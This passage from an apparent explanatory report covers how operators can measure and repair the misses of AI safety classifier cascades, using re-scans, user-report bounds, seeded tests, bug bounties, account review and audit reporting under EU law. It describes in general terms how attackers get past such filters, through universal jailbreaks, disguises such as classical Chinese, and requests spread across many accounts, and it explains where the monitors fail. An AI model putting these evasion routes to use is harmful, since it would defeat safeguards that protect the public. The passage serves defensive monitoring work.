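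Evidence from outside the transcript can help find misses. For example, a network log would record contact with a real company, whatever the model wrote about it. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

Some re-scans also cover only part of the traffic. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes two offline monitors that run on Anthropic's internal traffic at various sampling rates, with some categories scanned in full. A monitor that reads one transcript in 500 will almost certainly miss an incident that appears in only one transcript, so the operator needs to scan everything if a single incident would be serious.

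### What confirmed reports can prove

Suppose a re-scan of one day's traffic in the running example finds 40 confirmed leaks. The first stage escalated 900 harmful exchanges that day, so its recall is at most 900/940, or 95.7%. This limit holds even if the re-scan missed some leaks, because counting them would only lower recall.

Agarwal and colleagues develop this reasoning for reports from users. They haven't tested it on a platform's records. Their bound applies to the recall of the whole system:

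recall ≤ T ÷ (T + (1 − δ) × C).

T is the number of harmful items the system caught. C is the number of confirmed reports, meaning items the system left alone but the platform judged harmful after someone reported them. δ is the share of confirmed reports that weren't real misses, perhaps because the reviewer made a mistake or the policy had changed.

The cascade in the running example catches 855 harmful exchanges and misses 145, so its true recall is 85.5%. If users report 40 of the misses and δ is zero, the reports give an upper bound on recall of 855/895, or 95.5%.

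| Confirmed reports | Maximum possible recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 98.8% |
| 40 | 95.5% |
| 95 | 90.0% |
| 145 (every miss) | 85.5% |

People report the misses they notice and care about, so it would be wrong to treat the 40 as typical of the other 105. The bound doesn't rely on their being typical, because it uses only the fact that there were at least 40 misses, whoever reported them and why. If people report only the obvious cases, C is smaller and the maximum is further above the true value, but never below it. A late report can only lower the maximum, so the operator can check the figure as often as it likes without raising the risk of a false alarm.

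For the same reason, a low count doesn't show that the cascade missed little harm. Zero reports would give a maximum of 100% whether the cascade missed nothing or missed 90% of the harm. Low counts are likely in a chat service. Anthropic lets users report dangerous outputs from within its product, but people who were disturbed by an answer seem more likely to report it than people who wanted it.

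Reports are most useful for testing a claim. If the operator has promised 95% recall and has 855 catches, more than 45 genuine misses would show that it broke the promise. With 50 confirmed reports, recall is at most 94.5%, and the conclusion holds as long as fewer than 10% of the confirmations are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value of δ so readers can judge whether it is plausible.

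C should count each exchange once for each type of harm, and only exchanges from the same period as T. The platform must also have reached its new verdict using the same evidence and policy as the first time. If a reporter supplies new facts about the user, the filter didn't necessarily make a mistake.

T has to include every harmful item that any part of the system caught. If a separate process blocks another 400 harmful exchanges that the operator forgets to count, the calculated maximum is 95.5% when it should be 1,255/1,295, or 96.9%. Agarwal and colleagues consider this the weakest point of their method. An incomplete T can make a system look worse than it is, and an operator might have to check many separate processes to be sure T is complete.

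An operator that isn't sure how many of its refusals were correct has to use an upper limit for T rather than a best estimate. The simplest is the total number of refusals. That works well in the paper's example of a social network, which removes 1,000,000 posts, nearly all of them correctly, and later confirms 140,000 misses. The network's recall is therefore at most 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. But suppose the chat service refuses 5,000 exchanges a day and only 855 of the refusals are correct. Using 5,000 for T would raise the maximum recall from 95.5% to 99.2%, which is too high to be of much use. A chat operator therefore needs to audit a sample of its refusals before it can learn much from reports.

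### Why overlap between sources doesn't give a total

An operator with two lists of misses might hope to estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists do something similar with animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch another batch, and see how many of the second batch have marks. If 10% do, the first catch was probably about 10% of the lake. This is called capture–recapture, and the formula is

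estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ (number on both).

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an item more likely to be on the other, and that every item is equally easy to catch. Misses violate both assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues argue against using it to estimate wrongful removals from audits and appeals, because an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail the audit and to attract an appeal. They call the result too unstable to be useful. They don't discuss missed harms, but the same objection applies.

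Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 leaks in ten days of the running example are obvious and 800 are disguised. A re-scan finds 100 of the obvious leaks and 20 of the disguised ones. Reports find 80 obvious leaks and 20 disguised ones. If the two sources work independently within each group, about 40 leaks will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives 120 × 100 ÷ 40, or 300 leaks, when there are 1,000. First-stage recall would appear to be about 97% instead of 90%.

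The estimate can also be far too high if the re-scan covers only English and the reports come mostly from speakers of other languages, because the lists will hardly overlap. When only one or two items appear on both lists, a single extra match could halve the estimate.

The two lists do establish a minimum, because together they contain 180 different leaks. The cascade correctly caught 8,550 harmful exchanges over the ten days, so its recall was at most 8,550/8,730, or 97.9%. This upper bound is much less informative than a total would be, but it doesn't depend on how the lists overlap.

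### Seeded tests

An operator can put known harmful exchanges into live traffic and count how many the filter catches. Airports have tested X-ray screeners this way for years. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a fictional weapon into the image of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes it as the usual way airports measure a screener's detection rate.

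With seeded tests, the operator doesn't have to wait for rare events. If the first stage catches 294 of 300 seeds, its estimated recall on the seeded kinds of harm is 98%, with a 95% range of about 96% to 99%. A random audit would need millions of labels to be as precise. In the running example, a month of 1% random escalation covers 2,850,000 passed exchanges and still leaves a range of 86% to 93%. The seeds also pass through the real software, so they can reveal faults that an offline test would miss, such as a classifier that reads only the start of a long prompt.

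But the 98% applies only to harms like the seeds. Suppose that 900 of the running example's 1,000 daily harmful exchanges are of familiar kinds, and that the first stage catches 98% of those but only 18% of the 100 that use a new disguise. Its overall recall is then 90%. An operator that seeds only the familiar kinds will measure 98% every day, even if everyone switches to the new disguise.

Airport security researchers have run into this problem. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of threats that represent the items screeners are supposed to find, and pooling enough results for the statistics to be reliable. A safety team also faces opponents who invent new disguises, which it can add to its seeded tests only after discovering them.

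Seeds can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the method. If a screener notices odd edges around a fake gun, catching it isn't evidence that they would catch a real one. A classifier could similarly respond to the style of the staff who write the seeds, especially if the same people wrote its training examples. Seeds based on real misses and placed inside ordinary-looking conversations should be more realistic.

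The operator has to insert the seeds before the first stage, because putting them straight into the second stage's queue tests only the second stage. The operator should also record each stage's verdict separately and send every seed to the second stage regardless of the first stage's score, because a cascade's ordinary records don't show what the second stage would have done with content the first stage passed. If the first stage passes 50 of 1,000 seeds and the second stage flags 20 of those 50, the second stage catches only 40% of the first stage's misses on this material, even if it catches 95% of the seeds that the first stage escalated.

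A hidden marker on each seed keeps it out of the ordinary statistics and the training data. In the running example, 300 unmarked seeds a day would make harmful use look 30% more common than it is. The operator also has to stop any dangerous answer to a seed from reaching anyone who shouldn't have it.

Anthropic already runs a simple test of this kind. According to its February 2026 risk report, it regularly sends the same test prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's, and checks that the classifiers block the same content on each. This can reveal a classifier that is turned off or out of date on one platform, but it doesn't estimate recall, because all three could let through the same attack.

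The test also detects failures only on the platforms where it is run. At the time of that report, the classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms for months. The Next Web reports that Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms a source of risk. One test prompt that the classifiers should have blocked, sent through a contractor's account, would probably have revealed the problem immediately. An operator should therefore first list every route to the model, including internal and contractor routes, and then send test prompts through all of them.

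### Bug bounties and threat intelligence

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report ways past the filter. Anthropic's bounty paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in May 2025 and up to $45,000 by February 2026. By then, it had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Participants try to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions that the classifiers should block, and an automated check rates how informative the answers are.

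A successful submission proves that a method works, at least on those questions. It doesn't show how often real users have tried the method, because the participant was deliberately looking for it to earn money. To find out, the operator can search stored traffic for the same method. If the search finds 12 accounts that used it, those cases are confirmed, and 12 is a minimum count. If it finds none, either nobody used the method or those who did varied it enough that the search missed them.

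Bounty traffic is also useful for testing a re-scan, because the operator knows which attacks succeeded. In 2025, Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on this traffic to see how well they identified people who had bypassed the live defences. If 50 submissions beat the live filter and the monitor flags 40 of them, its recall on those submissions is 80%. Recall could be much lower on real leaks, where attackers aren't limited to the bounty's eight questions.

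A bounty that receives no submissions is hard to interpret, because the filter may be strong, the reward may be too small, or the people with the best jailbreaks may prefer to keep or sell them. Anthropic watches for signs that jailbreaks sell for more on the black market than it pays for them.

Anthropic also hires threat intelligence firms, which search the public internet and criminal forums for jailbreaks and stolen login keys. By February 2026 the firms had found no universal jailbreak for the upgraded classifiers when searching private spaces, and Anthropic knew of none in public. The company admits it is hard to tell whether the private searches found nothing because there was nothing to find or because the firms hadn't got into the right places.

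Anthropic has tried to express this evidence as a rate. In 2025 it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In February 2026 it reported that it knew of none in the previous six months or more, better than it had predicted. This rate is a share of days, not of exchanges, and it leaves out any jailbreak that its discoverer kept private, although Anthropic considers that threat less likely.

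Published case studies have the same limits. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents some of the misuse cases it found between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases can show a safety team what real attackers do, which helps it choose seeds or training examples. They can't show how common any of this misuse is, because they include only people Anthropic noticed, and not all of them.

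### Following the account

Harmful exchanges rarely occur alone. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. When the system catches one harmful exchange, the operator can search the exchanges it passed from the same account for others it missed.

Doing this for every escalation would take far too many checks, because the running example has 500,000 escalations a day and nearly all are harmless. Starting only from flags that the second stage upheld is more realistic. If there were 5,000 of those a day, each on a different account with 100 stored exchanges, the second stage would have 500,000 extra checks a day, doubling its work. The operator could reduce the extra checks by having a person confirm each flag first.

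How much the review finds depends on whether the misses are concentrated among a few people. Suppose that 500 people each have 60 harmful exchanges in a month, or 30,000 in total, and that the first stage catches 90% of them. The misses might be spread evenly, at about six per person. Or 50 people might disguise their exchanges in a way that the first stage always misses, while the other 450 use no disguise and are always caught.

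| Over a month | Misses spread evenly | Misses concentrated in 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage recall | 90% | 90% |
| Leaks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People with at least one harmful exchange escalated | 500 | 450 |
| Leaks on those people's accounts | 3,000 | 0 |

Account review can find every missed harm if the misses are spread evenly across users, but it finds none if they are concentrated among users who have never triggered an escalation. Real cases presumably fall somewhere in between, though a universal jailbreak produces something close to the concentrated case. A team that reviews hundreds of accounts and finds few missed harms might conclude that the filter rarely misses any, when the team has looked only at the people the filter can catch.

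Random escalation gives the review another way to start. With 1% of passed exchanges escalated at random, the chance that at least one of a person's 60 leaks is in the sample is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

If the operator escalates a random 1% of passed traffic, someone with a single leak has a 1% chance of having it escalated. The chance of at least one escalation is about 10% for someone with ten leaks and about 95% for someone with 300. To reach 95% for someone with 60 leaks, the operator would have to escalate about 4.9% of passed traffic.

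These chances don't depend on whether the misses are correlated, because exchanges are drawn regardless of what they contain. In the right-hand column, about 23 of the 50 people would have at least one leak in the sample. Their full histories contain roughly 1,360 leaks, compared with 30 in the random sample alone.

Correlation matters again when the second stage reads the sampled exchange. If the disguise also works on the second stage, that stage will probably clear every exchange from that person, and the chance of discovery falls from 45% to almost zero. Sampling more of that person's exchanges won't help much. The operator needs a different checker or a human reviewer who can recognise the disguise.

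The leaks that account review adds can't go into the audit as if they were random finds. Giving each of the 1,360 a weight of 100 would produce an estimate of 136,000 leaks instead of 3,000. The chance of finding an account with *m* leaks is 1 − 0.99ᵐ, so each of its leaks should have a weight of one divided by that chance. For an account with 60 leaks, the weight is about 2.2, and 1,360 × 2.2 gives about 3,000.

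The extra reading lowers the estimate's relative standard error only from about 18%, with the random sample alone, to about 16%, because the 1,360 leaks come from just 23 people. Account review is much better for discovering what people got past the filter, and for collecting new disguises to test, than for measuring recall.

It also gives little protection against someone who needs only one or two answers. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards as a whole are weaker against threats that require only a small amount of help. People can also spread their requests over many accounts. If someone sends 60 harmful requests from 60 accounts, there is still a 45% chance that the random sample includes at least one of them, but that account's history would contain nothing else. The operator would have to link the accounts by other evidence, such as a shared payment card or an identical unusual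 prompt.

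## Repairing the filter and reporting its misses

When reviewers confirm a leak, the operator needs to find out why the first stage passed it. Retraining won't help if a software fault kept the exchange from reaching the filter. Before changing anything, staff should save the whole conversation along with its score and the threshold, model and policy in force at the time, so they can replay it.

### Sorting leaks by cause

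Staff can work down this table and stop at the first row that fits.

| What staff find | Cause | Repair | Sign that the repair failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs contain no score | The exchange never reached the filter | Fix the route, and escalate anything without a score | Test prompts sent by that route still get no score |
| Reviewers who follow the written policy label it harmless | Gap in the policy | Rewrite the policy, relabel the examples and retrain | Reviewers still disagree about similar exchanges |
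| The score crosses the threshold once the filter gets the whole conversation | Missing context | Give the filter more of each conversation | Requests spread over more messages still pass |
| The score is slightly too low | Threshold too high | Lower the threshold | Similar leaks turn up just below the new threshold |
| The score is far too low, even with full context | A harm or disguise absent from training | Retrain on new harmful and harmless examples | New variations still score low, or harmless exchanges on the same subject score high |

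If the leaks come from a random audit, counting them by cause shows which repair would help most. Suppose a month of 1% random escalation in the running example finds 30 leaks: 12 with an unfamiliar disguise, eight just below the threshold, five with missing context, three from a policy gap and two with no score. Each represents about 100 leaks, so disguises account for about 1,200 a month and unscored exchanges for about 200. The estimates from smaller counts are very rough (a count of two could mean anything from 24 to 720 leaks), but the operator should still fix any routing fault that leaves exchanges unscored, because attackers might learn to trigger it.

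A broader policy also changes what counts as a leak, so the leak count can rise even if the filter is no worse. The operator should relabel the old audit sample under the new policy before comparing the two periods.

Staff should also run each leak through the second stage. If the second stage clears it, repairing the first stage alone won't stop the user from getting the answer. For example, if the second stage clears nine of the 12 disguised leaks, a perfect first-stage repair would stop only about 300 of the 1,200 such leaks each month.

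### How well quick repairs work

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic tested whether training on known attacks protects against later ones. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into two halves by date. A language model wrote variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on those variations. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days.

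Splitting by date makes this a fairer test than a random split, which would put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. The result is good evidence that a quick repair stops more attacks of the kinds already arriving. It doesn't show how long attackers would need to find a new kind, because the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier. Anthropic expects some attacks to get around such repairs entirely and require a different defence.

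The repair also raised the false positive rate on GPQA-bio, a set of difficult biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks that training on more harmless advanced biology would probably reduce this. In a first stage, several repairs like this could together raise the escalation rate noticeably.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a largely automatic system for repairing a safety filter. The security company Sangfor, where some of them work, has used it on a commercial filter since April 2026. That filter is a single small language model, but the same method could repair the first stage of a cascade.

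The system creates different training examples for new disguises and new subjects. For a disguise, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, it disguises both harmful and harmless requests so that the filter doesn't learn to flag everything in classical Chinese. For a new subject, such as help with gambling, all the harmless examples are also about that subject (some discourage gambling, for instance), so the filter can't do well by flagging every mention of it.

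The repair raised the filter's recall on gambling from 43% to 99% and cut its false positive rate from 18% to 1.5%. The harmless examples matter because a filter can wrongly flag harmless material on an unfamiliar subject as well as miss harmful material. Before its repair for role-play prompts, the same filter caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

Each repair took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in such languages. Human staff then took over.

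These results cover only threats that staff had already identified, so they don't show how much harm the filter misses overall. The system releases a new version if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on each earlier threat since the previous version. Small losses could therefore add up from version to version, as in the retraining loop described earlier. That didn't happen here. After six rounds, F1 was at least 96% on the main test set for each of the six threats reported in detail. But an operator should compare each version with the best earlier one as well as the previous one.

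Noticing that a filter needs repair can be harder than repairing it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when prompts look unusual. The filter needed only two updates to reach its best performance on some familiar jailbreak templates. When Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation, it never updated, because the text looked ordinary. They were testing a rival to their own system, but one would expect this weakness in a method that looks for unusual prompts.

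### Measuring the repaired filter

An operator can't measure a repair by rescoring the leaks used to make it. Suppose the operator in the running example retrains on the 30 leaks from June's audit, and the new version escalates 27 of them. Judged by those 30, leaks have fallen to 10 a day and first-stage recall has risen to 99%, but a new random sample in July finds 18 leaks, or 60 a day, which puts recall at about 94%. The filter did better on June's leaks because it had trained on those conversations. Rescoring them would also exaggerate the improvement if the operator had instead lowered the threshold until the filter caught 27 of the 30.

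Rescoring June's leaks also doesn't count harmful exchanges that the old version caught and the new one misses. The old version escalated 27,000 harmful exchanges in June. If the new version would pass 2% of them, it would add 540 leaks a month, none of which could appear in June's sample of passed traffic.

The simplest solution is to use each sample first for measurement and then for training. The operator measures the June filter on June's sample and records the result. Staff can then train on June's leaks and measure the new version on a sample drawn after it goes live. This wastes no labels, but the operator learns how well the repair worked only after releasing it.

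To compare candidates before release, the operator needs some leaks that the training team hasn't seen. A computer can randomly assign half the accounts in the sample to training and keep the rest hidden from the team. It should assign whole accounts because one person's attempts are often near-copies of each other.

The locked half would contain only about 15 leaks, and it becomes less reliable each time the team uses it to choose a version. Suppose 20 candidates would each catch 60% of such leaks in the long run. If their results on the 15 were independent, the best candidate would typically catch 12 or 13, an apparent rate of at least 80%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that tuning a system against a known audit set inflates the audit's result, and they recommend refreshing the set. Ming and colleagues appear to use the same test sets to approve versions and report scores, though the effect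 is probably small because there are so few attempts per threat.

### Telling a real rise from chance

If the audit finds 30 leaks one month and 42 the next, from samples of equal size, that is weak evidence of a rise. If the true leak rate hasn't changed, each of the 72 leaks was equally likely to fall in either month, and the later month would get 42 or more about 10% of the time. With 30 leaks in the first month, the second would need at least 49 for a difference that large, in either direction, to have less than a 5% chance of happening by luck.

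With smaller counts, even a large change could be due to chance. If an audit finds three leaks one month and eight in a later month, from samples of the same size, chance alone would put at least eight of the eleven in the later month about 11% of the time. If the leak rate hasn't changed but the later sample is twice as large, it would be expected to contain two thirds of the leaks.

Failing this test doesn't show that leaks are steady. The counts of 30 and 42 are compatible with anything from a 12% fall to more than a doubling. If a rise that large would be serious, the operator should escalate a larger random share for a while instead of waiting for next month's count.

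A real rise in leaks also may not mean that the filter has got worse. If leaks rise from 3,000 to 4,900 a month while harmful escalations rise from 27,000 to 44,100, first-stage recall is still 90%. More people are attempting harm, and the filter is catching the same share of it. The operator should track both recall and the number of leaks, because the extra 1,900 leaks matter whatever caused them.

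At least one false alarm becomes likely when an operator checks many languages or products separately. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 39.7% across 20 groups and 92.0% across 100. The operator can set a stricter limit for each group, or retest any group that raises an alarm. The retest needs a new sample because the old one raised the alarm partly by luck.

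### A report that outsiders can check

For claims based on appeals and user reports, Agarwal and colleagues list what another analyst would need to reconstruct the result. The list includes the exact traffic and dates, the model and policy versions, the sampling and weighting rules, and whether the platform measured each error rate or assumed it. An audit of passed traffic needs the same information. A report on the running example for June might look like this:

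| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Traffic covered | 300,000,000 exchanges in all languages, 1–30 June |
| Traffic excluded | A further 20,000,000 exchanges that contracts forbid staff to read; filtered but not audited, and left out of every figure below |
| Versions | The same model, threshold and policy all month |
| Escalation rate | 15,000,000 exchanges, or 5%, not counting random escalations |
| Harmful exchanges escalated | About 27,000, of which the second stage caught 25,650 |
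| Audit sample | 2,850,000 passed exchanges, each drawn with a 1% chance |
| Leaks found | A language model flagged 2,878 exchanges and experts upheld 28 |
| Labeller error | The model caught 45 of 60 known misses, or 75% |
| Estimated leaks | About 3,730 (95% interval 2,500 to 5,600) |
| First-stage recall, live traffic | 88% (83% to 92%) |
| First-stage recall, seeded test | 98% of 300 exchanges, familiar kinds of harm only |
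| Second-stage recall on escalated harmful exchanges | 95% (93% to 97%), based on rechecking a random 2% of the exchanges it cleared |
| Cascade recall | 83% (79% to 87%) |
| Use of the sample | Nobody trained or tuned the filter on it before calculating these figures |

A reader can redo the main calculation. The estimated number of leaks is 28 × 100 ÷ 0.75, or about 3,730, so the estimated first-stage recall is 27,000 ÷ (27,000 + 3,730), or 88%. The true recall in the running example is 90%, which is inside the interval.

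The calculation still relies on the 60 known misses being typical of the leaks in the sample, and on the experts being right. A reader also can't tell from the report whether the operator drew the sample at random. An outside auditor with access to the records could rerun the draw and relabel some of the exchanges, including ones the labelling model didn't flag.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. In the running example, even a filter that was switched off would be 99.99% accurate.

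The reporting templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which apply from July 2025, are more specific. Companies must report the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system and explain how they calculated them, but only "for automatically removed content". If companies take that wording literally, recall will always be 100%, the same uninformative result an operator gets by measuring recall only on escalated exchanges. Companies could sensibly read recall as the share of all harmful content that their systems removed, but the templates don't require them to sample what their systems left up.

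Two other parts of the templates come closer to an audit of passed traffic. Companies must report a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to illegal or rule-breaking content, and that figure is hard to produce without sampling what people saw. The templates also list the false omission rate, another name for the leak rate, as an example of an error measure companies may describe.

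Companies still have a lot of freedom. Wei and colleagues, who wrote before the final templates, point out that a platform could measure recall over everything visible or only over posts that users had reported, and could judge posts against the law or its own rules, all of which can change the figure. Agarwal and colleagues add that the Act doesn't require platforms to set a recall target in advance, so they can publish a poor result without having missed any target.

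The EU's AI Act is similarly vague. Wei and colleagues note that it requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't mention precision or recall. Neither that wording nor the platform templates show whether a law or code for frontier AI requires audits of unflagged chat traffic, so chat service operators have to check those rules separately.

### The dispute over publishing leak rates

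Companies reasonably worry that details of their filters' misses will help attackers. Anthropic redacted its published 2025 safeguards report partly to withhold information that could enable threat actors. A table of leak rates by language or disguise would show attackers where to start. An overall rate is much less useful to them, because knowing that the first stage misses 12% of harmful exchanges doesn't show them how to write one that it will miss. Publishing the rate might encourage some people to try, but attackers can already test a public chat service. A company could publish the overall rate, show the breakdown to an outside auditor in confidence, and release details of each weakness after repairing it.

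Publishing could also put the companies that audit most thoroughly at a disadvantage. A company that audits millions of exchanges will report thousands of leaks, while one that reads a few hundred may report none. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar problem with audits of wrongful removals, where the platform chooses the sample size and a smaller audit is less likely to find something embarrassing.

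Comparing companies by the lower end of the interval for recall, instead of by leaks found, largely solves this. Suppose two companies have the same traffic and first-stage catches as the running example. One labels 10,000 passed exchanges and finds no leaks, so it can only rule out recall below 24%. The other labels 2,850,000 and finds 30 leaks, so it can rule out recall below 86%. The company that found more leaks has the better result, because it has shown that its filter catches most of the harm. The comparison is fair only if both companies use similar definitions of harm and report their labellers' errors.

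Agarwal and colleagues also consider objections to making companies declare targets in advance. A company might choose a target so low that it can't miss, or redefine the traffic the target covers. They suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally, fix the definition of the traffic at the same time, and give a reason for any change. To limit the burden, they would require separate targets only where there is enough traffic for a useful check, and have the company report what share of its service has one. They would let the company choose its method, provided it discloses the choice, because a single compulsory method could cause every company to make the same mistake.
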